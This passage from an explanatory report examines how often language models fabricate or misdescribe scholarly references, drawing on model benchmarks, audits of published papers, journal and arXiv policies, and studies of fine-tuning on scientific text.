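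When the models fabricated a reference, they generally produced a new one rather than repeating a false reference already in circulation. The titles they gave for those 50 passages had an average similarity of 0.34, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the fabricated titles in print, and the identifiers almost never matched.

### Invented coauthors

Among the verifiable references, the journal was correct in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was correct in only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the model typically got the first author right and invented the others. Suppose Okafor, Lind and Ramos wrote a paper. A model might give its title, journal and year correctly but list the authors as Okafor, Patel and Schmidt.

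A likely reason is that scientific prose usually cites a paper with several authors as "Okafor et al.", so the first author's name appears with the subject and year far more often than the coauthors' names. A model could avoid the error by shortening the list, because the researchers accepted "et al." if the names before it were correct and in order.

Finding a real paper and describing it correctly seem to be partly separate abilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave almost the same share of verifiable references, but Opus 4.6 named the authors correctly in 78.7% of them and Sonnet 4.5 in only 28.7%. As a result, 54.6% of all responses from Opus 4.6 were correct in every field, the best result in the study, compared with 19.9% for Sonnet 4.5. These estimates are imprecise because the study used only 69 passages, and the 95% confidence interval for the 54.6% figure runs from 41.8%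 to 66.9%.

Models also gave wrong identifiers for real papers. One model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and cardiovascular disease but the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. Another attached an economics paper's identifier to a real title on immunotherapy. A scientist who searched for either title would find the paper and might not notice the wrong identifier.

A reference that is correct in every field may still be the wrong one for the passage. Topaz and colleagues did not judge whether the papers supported the text, so a model could succeed by naming any real paper. In an older test, CiteME (Press and colleagues, 2024), models had to identify the paper that an excerpt cites. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that leading models of the time scored 4% to 18% on this test, and human experts 70%.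 Current models would probably do better, but the gap suggests that models give suitable references less often than real ones.

### How refusals change the fabrication rate

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate in the study, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, saying it could not supply reliable bibliographic information. It therefore answered about 48 of every 100 prompts, and about 10 of those answers were fabricated references, or 21.3%. Three models fabricated a smaller share of their answers: Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.3%), GPT-5.5 (14.5%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (18.6%).

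The lower figure is the chance that a request produces a fabricated reference. The higher figure is the chance that a reference the model has given is fabricated, which matters more to a scientist deciding whether to trust that reference.

Abstention helps most when a model declines the questions it would have got wrong. Opus 4.8 showed little sign of doing this when compared with Opus 4.6, which almost never declined. Per prompt, Opus 4.8 gave 45% fewer fabricated references but also 55% fewer verifiable ones. If a verifiable reference earns one point and a partial match earns nothing, Opus 4.8 scores higher than Opus 4.6 only if each fabrication loses more than about five points, a penalty that a journal might well choose.

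The comparison is rough because the two models may have memorized different papers, and Opus 4.8 gave only 382 responses. A better experiment would make the same model answer the prompts it had declined. If it fabricated references far more often on those than on the prompts it had chosen to answer, that would show it had declined the prompts where fabrication was more likely.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, declined 14.9% of the time and fabricated 38.4% of its answers. The other 24 models declined less than 3% of the time, and most never declined. One would expect this if training rewards guessing, but the experiment did not test the cause.

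### Field, recency and the wording of the request

In Topaz's test, models had to supply a reference to fit a particular passage. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser's March 2026 audit of ten models, asked for lists of papers on topics such as the seismic retrofit of masonry buildings. The prompt told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight, so a model that could recall only five had to break one of the instructions.

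The audit covered mostly small and mid-sized models and collected 69,557 references. Software compared each reference with three indexes and scored the match from 0 to 100, with 60% of the weight on the title and 20% each on authors and year. When a score of 80 or more counted as a match, the rate of unverified references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. With a cut-off of 65, it ranged from 9.3% to 23.8%.

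The looser cut-off probably gives a better estimate of fabrication. Naser used a model with web search to check 75 references that scored between the two cut-offs, and it classified 71 as real.

The rate varied by field. At the stricter cut-off, it was 26.6% for language processing and AI, 39.4% for biomedicine, 41.8% for climate and environmental science, and 50.1% for structural engineering. Naser attributes this to training text, since AI researchers post much of their work on open websites, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. Naser also describes an experiment in which Linardon and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern within one field. GPT-4o fabricated 6% of references on major depressive disorder but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

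All ten models also did worse on recent work. When the prompt asked for significant recent advances, 74.1% of references failed the stricter test, compared with 55.0% when it asked for the most important and influential papers. This fits the exception that Kalai and Vempala made for very recent papers. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* reports that Niimi (2025) likewise found that models reproduce a paper's details more accurately the more often other papers cite it.

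The audit's overall rate of 41.7% is lower than both 74.1% and 55.0%, so it must cover more than those two kinds of request. It seems to include another part of the audit, in which models picked papers from a supplied list of real ones. If so, the rates for individual models and fields also understate how often the models failed when working from memory alone.

The audit also had a condition in which no one requested references, and the prompt included the instruction "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references." The ten models gave none across 3,030 responses. Naser concluded that requests for citations, rather than any intrinsic tendency of the models, cause fabrication. But the result shows only that the models followed an instruction not to cite. It doesn't show how often a model would add false references if a scientist asked for the introduction to a paper without mentioning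 references.

Other changes to the request seem to matter less. *GhostCite* reports no consistent effect from asking models to reason step by step or from changing how many references they had to produce at once.

Repeating the request can help to identify false references. In Naser's audit, 88.9% of the references that a model gave in at least two of three runs matched a real paper, against 28.6% of those it gave only once. Agreement between models was a stronger sign that a reference was real. Of the titles that at least three models gave, 95.6% matched a real paper, against 16.5% of those that only one model gave. If these figures include references that models picked from the supplied lists, they exaggerate the benefit, because models choosing from the same list of real papers will often agree. The principle is still sound, because a correctly recalled title is the same every time, while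 invented titles tend to change from one run to the next.

### The same models in two tests

Five models appear in both studies, and their results differ greatly:

| Model | Fabricated, Topaz and colleagues | Unverified, Naser, stricter cut-off | Unverified, Naser, looser cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.4% | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 81.4% | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.1% | 33.5% | 11.8% |
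| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 43.9% | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.7% | 56.8% | 22.8% |

Part of the difference comes from the matching rules and from the supplied lists in Naser's audit, but the tasks also differ in difficulty. A model asked to list important papers on a topic can choose the ones it knows best, and the papers cited correctly in Naser's audit were mostly famous. Filling a gap in a passage is harder because the passage sets the subject, and a gap in a manuscript usually calls for a specific paper. Topaz's figures are therefore probably closer to what happens when a scientist asks a model to add a citation to a finished sentence.

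Claude Haiku 4.5 has the lowest rate of the five models in Topaz's test and the highest in the other study. Its refusals explain only some of this difference, because it would still have the lowest rate in Topaz's test if the researchers counted only the answers given. A ranking from one kind of request may therefore not hold for another.

### How often the models of autumn 2026 guess

The newest model in these reference studies is Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, and the nearest evidence for these comes from a test of general knowledge. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced this test in *AA-Omniscience*. It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics.

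Artificial Analysis calculates a "hallucination rate" by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it does not know the answer, not how often its answers are wrong. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, so results from *AA-Omniscience v1.1* are not directly comparable with those from the first version.

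On the first version, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate for OpenAI's leading model fell from 92% to 51% when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Google's Gemini 4 Argon then scored 15%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), but it also answered fewer questions correctly than GPT-6 Astra (50% against 63%).

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates on the revised version of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's next models did not continue the improvement. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

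The company also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With some arithmetic, the published figures show what the rates mean as a share of all questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 46 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 48 | 50% |

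Claude Opus 5.5 gave far more correct answers than Argon but also far more wrong ones, and their scores are nearly equal if each wrong answer loses one point. With a larger penalty, Argon would clearly score higher. Carbon answered ten percentage points more of the questions correctly than Argon while guessing only slightly more often, so a model can gain knowledge without guessing whenever it doesn't know the answer.

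These questions do not ask for references, and a model that answers "I don't know" to a factual question may still invent a citation when a sentence seems to need one. But the results show that leading models differ widely in how readily they guess, and that a newer model may guess more often than the one it replaces.

### From a test to a manuscript

The 55.4% fabrication rate in Topaz's experiment is a poor estimate of the share of references in AI-assisted papers that are false. Scientists already have many of their references before they open a chatbot, and they can delete any they cannot find. Coauthors, reviewers and editors may catch others. Topaz's group also included small models that few scientists would choose for writing, and requested a reference every time. In a separate audit of 2.5 million published biomedical papers, the group flagged thousands of suspected fabrications,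 a tiny fraction of all the references in those papers.

Searching for a title exposes most fabricated references in seconds, but it may not reveal invented coauthors unless someone compares the full list of names. References that misdescribe real papers could therefore be published more often than fabricated ones, even though the models in Topaz's experiment produced fewer of them.

These rates also do not apply to models that can search. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that models with web search still fabricated 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited. The difference between this range and the much higher rates above does not measure the benefit of search, because a web address is not a full reference and the models and questions were different.

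Topaz and colleagues expect search to help, since the models in their study already named a real paper in more than four out of ten responses. Because the models often invented the coauthors, the researchers recommend that the search software supply the complete record from an index rather than leave the model to fill in the missing details.

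## Audits of references in published papers

An audit of published papers counts only the false references that nobody caught before publication. The two largest audits date from May 2026. Both found a sharp rise in false references after language models came into wide use, but their totals for biomedical journals differ widely.

### Estimating false references from unmatched titles

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. Some of the papers were preprints, which authors post online before or without peer review, from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The rest came from a random 10% sample of PubMed Central, which holds the full text of biomedical journal articles.

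The check had four steps:

1. Software extracted the title from each reference and looked for it in two open indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It found 95.1% of the references.
2. A language model removed entries that were probably not academic works, such as news articles. This left 2.33% unmatched.
3. The software extracted the remaining titles more carefully and searched again, which left 1.54%.
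4. The researchers looked for the rest in Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if they found a clear match, or if several papers had cited a work with the same title.

Some real references fail all four steps because they are obscure or because the software misread them. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated the earlier share as their method's ordinary error rate and the later excess as hallucination. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 references went unmatched in 2022 and 139 in 2025. The estimate would be 39 hallucinated references per 10,000, or 0.39%, but the method could not identify which 39 of the 139 were hallucinated.

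The estimates for August 2025, the last month of data, were:

| Collection | Share of references hallucinated | Number in that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The researchers estimated 146,932 hallucinated references in the four collections for 2025, assuming that the trends continued to December. Almost two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central. Its figure of 8,140 must have been scaled up from the 10% sample, which holds too few references to yield that many in a month. The SSRN rate may not be typical of SSRN as a whole, because the two SSRN figures together imply only about 40,000 references in August, far below the collection's monthly average.

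Zhao and colleagues consider their total a likely lower bound. Their check misses references that pair a real title with invented coauthors, and nonexistent works that several papers have already cited. Anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022 would inflate the estimate, but a purely technical cause is unlikely because the rise appeared in all four collections, and the researchers obtained each collection's references in a different way.

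### Few false references in many papers

In most of the collections, the increase in unmatched references was spread across many papers and did not come from a small number of worthless papers full of invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. In PubMed Central, the increases were 1.4 and 0.02 points. Heavily affected papers were more common on SSRN, where their share rose by 2.0 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models give authors a mixture of real and false references, and that some authors use these without checking them all.

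To test the link with AI, the researchers used the wording of arXiv abstracts to estimate how heavily their authors had used language models. Subfields with more signs of AI writing had more hallucinated references, and so did individual papers. The correlation across subfields was 0.44, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation between them. These results do not show that the same tool wrote the abstract and the references, since an author may use one program to polish prose and another to find literature.

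Less experienced researchers also seem more likely to include hallucinated references. Last authors on arXiv papers with hallucinated references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. Small teams had higher rates too, perhaps because fewer people read the reference list.

Real scientists named in hallucinated references had published, on average, 68.8% more papers than those named in comparable real references. This is consistent with the idea that a familiar name can suppress a model's "I don't know" response, as it did when Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with another group's paper.

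### What moderators and journals let through

arXiv's moderators do not systematically check reference lists, but they reject many manuscripts for other faults. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 rejected manuscripts and found that 2.2% of their references were hallucinated by August 2025, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Because arXiv accepts far more manuscripts than it rejects, an estimated 78.8% of hallucinated references still reached the site.

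The researchers also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication. Of the hallucinated references in the preprints, 85.3% remained in the published articles. The sample contains only preprints that a journal accepted, so it excludes any manuscript that an editor rejected because of its references and that no other journal accepted. The figure therefore shows that journals seldom correct the reference lists of papers they accept, but it doesn't show how many false references they stop by rejecting papers.

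Many problematic references may never reach publication. Naddaf and Quill (2026) report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a *Nature* feature, that software from Grounded AI flags roughly ten times as many problematic references in submissions as in publications. The figure comes from Grounded AI, which sells the software to publishers.

### The *Lancet* audit

Topaz's group, which ran the experiment on 26 models, published its audit of biomedical papers as a letter in *The Lancet*. The audit covered nearly 2.5 million articles in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026. *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes the procedure.

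The software took each reference that carried a PubMed number, retrieved the article with that number, and compared the two. Filters then removed mismatches that came only from formatting or abbreviation. The software searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If it found the title, the group recorded a reference error, because the article was real and only the number was wrong. If no index contained the title, the group classed the reference as fabricated.

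The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one. The rate rose to one in 458 for 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. As in the other audit, most affected papers had few fabricated references, and 91% had one or two. In a paper on urinary surgery, however, 18 of the 30 references the group checked were fabricated. The fabricated references fitted the paper's narrow subject and named real urologists as authors.

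The group estimated that 91% of the references its system flagged as fabricated really were. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) points out that the group did not estimate what share of all fabricated references the system found. The audit therefore shows that thousands of fabricated references are in print, but the total is unknown.

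### Why the totals for PubMed Central differ

Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 hallucinated references in August 2025, twice as many as the *Lancet* audit found in more than three years. Much of the gap probably comes from references without a PubMed number, which Topaz's group did not check. These made up about 23% of the references in the papers it audited.

A nonexistent article has no PubMed number, so a fabricated reference could enter the *Lancet* audit only if a model had invented a number for it or software had attached another article's number. Most fabrications may well be among the references without numbers. If 0.27% of all references were false and nearly all the false ones lacked a number, about 1.2% of the unchecked references would be false. This is only a rough calculation, but it shows that the two audits need not contradict each other.

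The two audits also handle doubtful cases differently. Topaz's group counted individual references that failed every check. Zhao and colleagues subtracted one rate from another, so their estimate includes false references that nobody could identify individually, along with any real references that became harder to match after 2022. The *Lancet* total is best treated as a minimum, and the larger estimate as a guide to the scale of the problem.

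Naddaf and Quill describe a third count, in which *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI analysed about 4,000 publications from 2025 in all subjects. Software ranked the publications by suspicion, and the journalists checked the top 100 by hand. In 65 they found at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. The suspicious references in another 22 were genuine, and the remaining 13 cases were unclear.

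Those 65 publications are 1.6% of the sample. That is about seven times the *Lancet* audit's rate for 2025, although the samples cover different subjects. If the rate held for all scholarly publishing, more than 110,000 publications from 2025 would contain a false reference. The journalists did not check the other 3,900 or so publications by hand, so they probably missed some false references.

### What the false references look like

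*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* classifies probable hallucinations in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the accepted papers, and its staff confirmed 100 probable hallucinations in 53 of them. The study's single author sorted these by their most obvious fault. Sixty-six were wholly invented, 27 mixed real and false details, and four paired an invented description with a working link or identifier for a different paper. Two contained unfilled template text, and the main fault in the remaining one was a plausible but nonexistent title.

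Some of the faulty references should have been easy to spot, such as one that listed its authors as "John Smith and Jane Doe" and another that listed "Firstname Lastname and Others". A reference to MuSR, a real test of reasoning, was harder to catch because it omitted two authors, added another researcher and gave the wrong conference. References with a working link to the wrong paper may be the most deceptive, since a reviewer who clicks the link sees a real article and may stop checking.

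One false reference had already appeared in an early version of another team's preprint, and that team later corrected it. The study suggests that a model learned the reference from the preprint during training. Alternatively, the NeurIPS authors may have copied it themselves, or two models may have invented the same title.

In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) compared the proceedings of four supercomputing conferences from 2021, before ChatGPT, with those from 2025, and looked up every suspicious reference by hand. They found no references with untraceable titles in 2021 and 38 in 2025, spread over 13 of 353 papers and all four conferences. Some of the 38 cited real papers under reworded titles, so they were misdescribed rather than fabricated. Human carelessness is a poor explanation for these errors, since none appeared in the 2021 proceedings.

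One otherwise untraceable title appeared on ResearchGate, a website where anyone can post a paper. The document had empty figures and bullet points instead of paragraphs. Someone had uploaded it on the citing paper's submission deadline. An automatic check that accepts any web page with a matching title would have passed this reference.

### Which tools the authors used

All four supercomputing conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, but no paper disclosed using it to generate references. Bienz and colleagues found one real reference whose link carried a ChatGPT tag, in a paper that acknowledged using AI only for grammar. Auditors therefore have to infer the use of AI from timing and writing style. The *Lancet* letter also mentions changes in indexing and paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, as possible contributors to the rise.

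Even when AI probably caused a false reference, an audit cannot show whether the model recalled it from memory, found it through a search or chose it from papers the author supplied, which limits what can be inferred from when false references increased. Both audits place the start of the steepest increase in mid-2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT. Topaz's group attributes the delay to the months journals take to publish papers, but this does not explain the delay on arXiv, where papers normally appear within days. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors turned to models for references once the tools could search the web. The increase does not show that search made models less accurate, because the number of false references depends on how many authors use AI as well as on how often it errs.

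A retraction occasionally reveals how false references got into a paper. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026), a Chinese news article whose title means roughly "Whose fault is it?", describes a commentary on the ageing brain that *PNAS* retracted in July 2026. The authors said they had used Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed numbers into formatted references and had not checked the result. Most of the dozen or more references matched nothing in public databases. The authors had supplied the numbers without the matching titles and names, so if Copilot did not look them up, it had to fill in the rest from what it learned in training. Supplying material protects against invention only if the material contains the facts the model has to write.

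Both large audits also accept any reference to a real work, whether or not it supports the sentence that cites it. A model that could cite only the 40 papers in a laboratory's folder would get a perfect score even if it cited the wrong paper every time. Zhao and colleagues consider real references that do not support the claim more common than nonexistent ones, and harder to detect. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, calls fabricated references the "tip of the iceberg" for the same reason.

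### Automatic checks at journals and conferences

Publishers have begun to screen references before review. According to Naddaf and Quill, the publisher Frontiers flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts, though some prove harmless. IOP Publishing runs Grounded AI's software on submissions to all the journals it owns. For ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references and flagged 9,000 for people to check. The flagged references appeared in about 1,000 manuscripts, and the organisers rejected manuscripts in which they confirmed a hallucination.

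People still have to check the references that the software flags, because it raises many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five freely available programs on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found that 71 were sound and 33 had problems.

| Program | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
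|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Nearly a third of the references in this test had problems, far more than in ordinary papers. At Zhao's rate for PubMed Central, 10,000 references would include 27 hallucinated ones. If RefChecker performed as it did in the test, it would catch 26 of them and also flag about 5,000 sound references, so about one flag in 200 would point to a hallucination. The test covered three documents, too few to predict how RefChecker would perform at a journal. Badalova and Mayr also attribute false alarms to errors in reading PDF files and gaps in the indexes, so a journal that collects references as structured data might get fewer of them.

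The organisers of ACL 2026, a leading conference on language processing, found references to nonexistent works in more than 100 papers they had already accepted.

### Retractions and suspensions

When Topaz's group finished its audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argued in a commentary in *The Lancet* that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. They reasoned that authors are responsible for the whole paper, and that retractions would make others check more carefully. Topaz told Retraction Watch that he would retract a paper if the false references were central to its conclusions. If only one or two incidental references were false, he thought a correction would be more proportionate, since many such errors are probably honest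 mistakes.

The disagreement is about what a false reference reveals about the rest of a paper. The stricter view is that it shows the authors did not check their work, which casts doubt on everything else. The other view is that a sound experiment remains sound even if an incidental sentence in the introduction cites a nonexistent article. David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, shares Topaz's view. He and Hosseini argue in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* that the purpose of the reference matters. In a literature review or a study of citation patterns, the references are the data, so inventing one can amount to fabricating data.

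Publishers and journals differ in how they handle false references. In November 2026, Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial by the editors of one of its education journals, who could not explain its false references, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026). In the same month, Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) reported that a pharmaceutical journal had left a false reference in place for a year. The reference credited Retraction Watch's cofounder with a nonexistent article in *Nature*.

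arXiv penalises authors directly. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced that authors who submit unchecked AI output face a one-year suspension. He did so in a thread on X rather than on arXiv's website, as Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, notes. According to CERN Courier (2026), the penalty requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as references to nonexistent papers or a model's leftover instruction to insert real results. All coauthors who agreed to the submission normally share responsibility. After the year, some must first get work through peer review elsewhere before arXiv will accept it.

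arXiv banned a group of authors over hallucinated references that same month, the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026) reports. Research-integrity experts welcomed the policy in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), but warned that arXiv might be unable to enforce it at scale. The site already uses a detection algorithm and complaints from readers to find suspect papers. It is also testing moderation tools built on language models, but in October Dietterich said that these were still far from deployment.

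## Experiments on training a model on a narrower body of text

To narrow the training text, developers have either trained a model from scratch on scientific writing or fine-tuned a general model on it. Fine-tuning can degrade some of what the model learned earlier.

### Galactica, a model trained from scratch

In 2022, Meta trained a model called Galactica from scratch on 106 billion tokens of text, while general models like GPT-3 used at least 300 billion (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, *Galactica*, 2022). The text included 48 million papers, which supplied 83% of the tokens. Most of the rest was code, reference works and scientific databases, and only 1% came from a filtered crawl of the web.

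Taylor and colleagues put special markers around every citation in the training text, so a user could request a reference by ending a passage with the opening marker. They tested this on 1,869 passages from arXiv papers. The largest version of the model, with 120 billion weights, named the cited paper 36.6% of the time, and the smallest version 7.1%. They counted every other answer as wrong, so the largest version's remaining 63.4% could include real but unsuitable papers as well as nonexistent ones. The best of three search programs found the right paper for 8.2% of the passages, and the researchers took the larger model's better result as a sign that models might one day replace search.

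Training Galactica on carefully selected text did not make it truthful in general. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about health, law, finance and other subjects, it scored 26%. OPT and BLOOM, two larger models trained on general text, scored 21% and 19%. Taylor and colleagues concluded that bad training data could not be the only reason models struggle with this test.

Meta put a demonstration of Galactica online in November 2022 and withdrew it after three days. VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) attributes the withdrawal to an outcry over hallucinations. In The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, two academics report that when they asked about concepts from their own fields, Galactica used the right vocabulary but confused the details of related algorithms. This is roughly what we would expect from the bound on facts seen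 only once, since papers in a field repeat its terms far more often than any one detail.

Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president for AI research, later told VentureBeat that Galactica had hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training. That may be true, but she offered no measurement to support it. Taylor and colleagues had themselves written that language models needed a way to verify their output, and that retrieval would probably still be needed for fine-grained facts.

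Later developers of scientific models have mostly started from general ones. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) identifies four families of openly available models for general scientific use, all fine-tuned from existing models. The best modern evidence on narrower training text therefore concerns fine-tuning.

### Scientific models and the general models behind them

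Abu Ahmad and colleagues built a test called SciFactCheck from 2,500 concepts, 500 in each of five fields: engineering, life sciences, physical sciences and mathematics, social sciences, and the humanities. Most of the concepts came from review articles with more than 100 citations. For each concept, they asked a model to write a 200-word paragraph from memory and then list references that supported it.

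The study tested 18 models. Seven were scientific models, each paired with the general model its developers had started from. This pairing is the study's main strength, because comparing unrelated models would mix the effect of scientific text with differences in size and age.

The citation score combines two quantities. Precision is the share of a model's references that are valid. Recall is the number of valid references divided by five, the median number that the models gave, and cannot exceed 1. The score is:

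2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a model gives four references and one is valid. Its precision is 1/4, or 0.25, and its recall is 1/5, or 0.20. The score is 2 × 0.25 × 0.20 ÷ 0.45, or 0.22. A reference counts as valid if its title closely matches a record in Crossref, a large index of publications. The software doesn't check the authors, journal or year, so many references with errors in those details still pass.

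All seven scientific models scored lower than their general counterparts. SciTulu-70B, for example, scored 0.177, compared with 0.300 for its base model. But the score also falls when a model gives fewer references, even if they are all real. A model that gives only two references, both real, scores 0.57, while one that gives three real references and two false ones scores 0.60.

This matters because the scientific models gave shorter lists. For lists with no more than five valid references, the formula reduces to 2 × valid ÷ (given + 5), which makes it possible to estimate from the published averages what share of the references were valid:

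| Scientific model | Citation score, general → scientific | References per answer, general → scientific | Estimated share valid, general → scientific |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciTulu-7B | 0.059 → 0.013 | 1.1 → 0.2 | 16% → 17% |
| SciTulu-70B | 0.300 → 0.177 | 5.1 → 2.1 | 30% → 30% |
| SciLitLLM-7B | 0.250 → 0.212 | 8.0 → 5.6 | 20% → 20% |
| SciLitLLM-14B | 0.323 → 0.278 | 5.7 → 5.5 | 30% → 27% |
| S1-Base-8B | 0.274 → 0.164 | 12.5 → 5.9 | 19% → 15% |
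| S1-Base-32B | 0.373 → 0.231 | 7.7 → 5.7 | 31% → 22% |
| OpenScholar-8B | 0.400 → 0.327 | 9.3 → 5.7 | 31% → 31% |

In four pairs, fine-tuning seems to have shortened the reference lists without making individual references less reliable. In the other three, the share of valid references probably fell. These estimates are rough because the number of references varied a lot between answers. If SciTulu-70B gave none for many concepts, the true share would be somewhat above 30%. Still, there is no clear sign that training on scientific papers made any of these models better at recalling real papers.

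### Checking the paragraphs

The researchers also split each paragraph into claims and checked them automatically. One measure compared the claims with the review article behind the concept (or, for the humanities, an encyclopedia entry). Five of the seven scientific models scored lower on this measure than their general counterparts, and the two SciTulu models scored about the same. The largest drop was from 0.671 for Qwen3-8B to 0.605 for S1-Base-8B, on a scale from 0 to 1.

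A second measure, used for only three pairs of models, was based on checking claims against web search results. SciLitLLM-7B scored lower than its base model (0.549 versus 0.594), SciTulu-70B scored about the same as its base model, and OpenScholar scored higher (0.629 versus 0.604). Abu Ahmad and colleagues think OpenScholar's gain probably comes from its design, which includes a literature search. But on the measure based on review articles, OpenScholar did slightly worse than its base model.

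Neither measure is very reliable. Human annotators judged a sample of 958 claims, and the measure based on review articles matched their verdicts on 61% of those they thought worth checking, which is barely better than chance after allowing for how often each verdict occurred. The web measure matched on 69%, but the annotators had used the same search results as their main evidence. Two people judging the same claims agreed only 72% of the time. The web results included some poor sources, and Facebook was the most common for the humanities. The citation check is more reliable, because it matched a manual check on 90% of 115 references.

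### Assertive wording and internal confidence

Abu Ahmad and colleagues report that the scientific models were less confident internally but more assertive in their wording. They measured internal confidence by the probability a model gave to the tokens it wrote, and the median works out to about 88% per token for the general models and 86% for the scientific ones. They measured assertiveness with software that rates the certainty of a sentence from 1 to 6, and the median was 4.84 for the general models and 4.87 for the scientific ones.

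The researchers suggest that fine-tuning teaches a model the confident style of scientific papers without the knowledge behind it. That would be worrying in scientific writing, because readers may take an assertive sentence as a sign of strong evidence. But the differences are small and less consistent than they appear from the group medians. Internal confidence fell in the four pairs with 7 or 8 billion weights and rose in the three larger pairs. Only S1-Base-8B and SciTulu-7B combined lower confidence with more assertive wording. Both SciLitLLM models were less assertive than their base models.

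Token probability is also an imperfect measure of a model's confidence in a claim. A model may give a word a low probability because several synonyms would fit equally well, even when it has the fact right.

### Medical models

Evidence from medicine supports the same conclusion, but the comparisons are looser. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026), a review, reports that general models gave hallucination-free answers a median 76.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for models specialised in medicine. The two groups did not differ significantly in general performance. The review suggests that a model trained on a narrow set of clinical texts learns strong associations and then applies them to cases they do not fit.

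The age and size of the models could explain much of this gap. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), for example, tested general models such as o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking alongside Meditron and Med-Alpaca, two medical models from 2023. If the general models do better in such a comparison, that doesn't show that medical training made the medical models worse.

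### What happens when fine-tuning adds new facts

The studies above compare finished models, whose developers made many choices at once. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) isolated one possible cause of harm, fine-tuning on facts that are new to the model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

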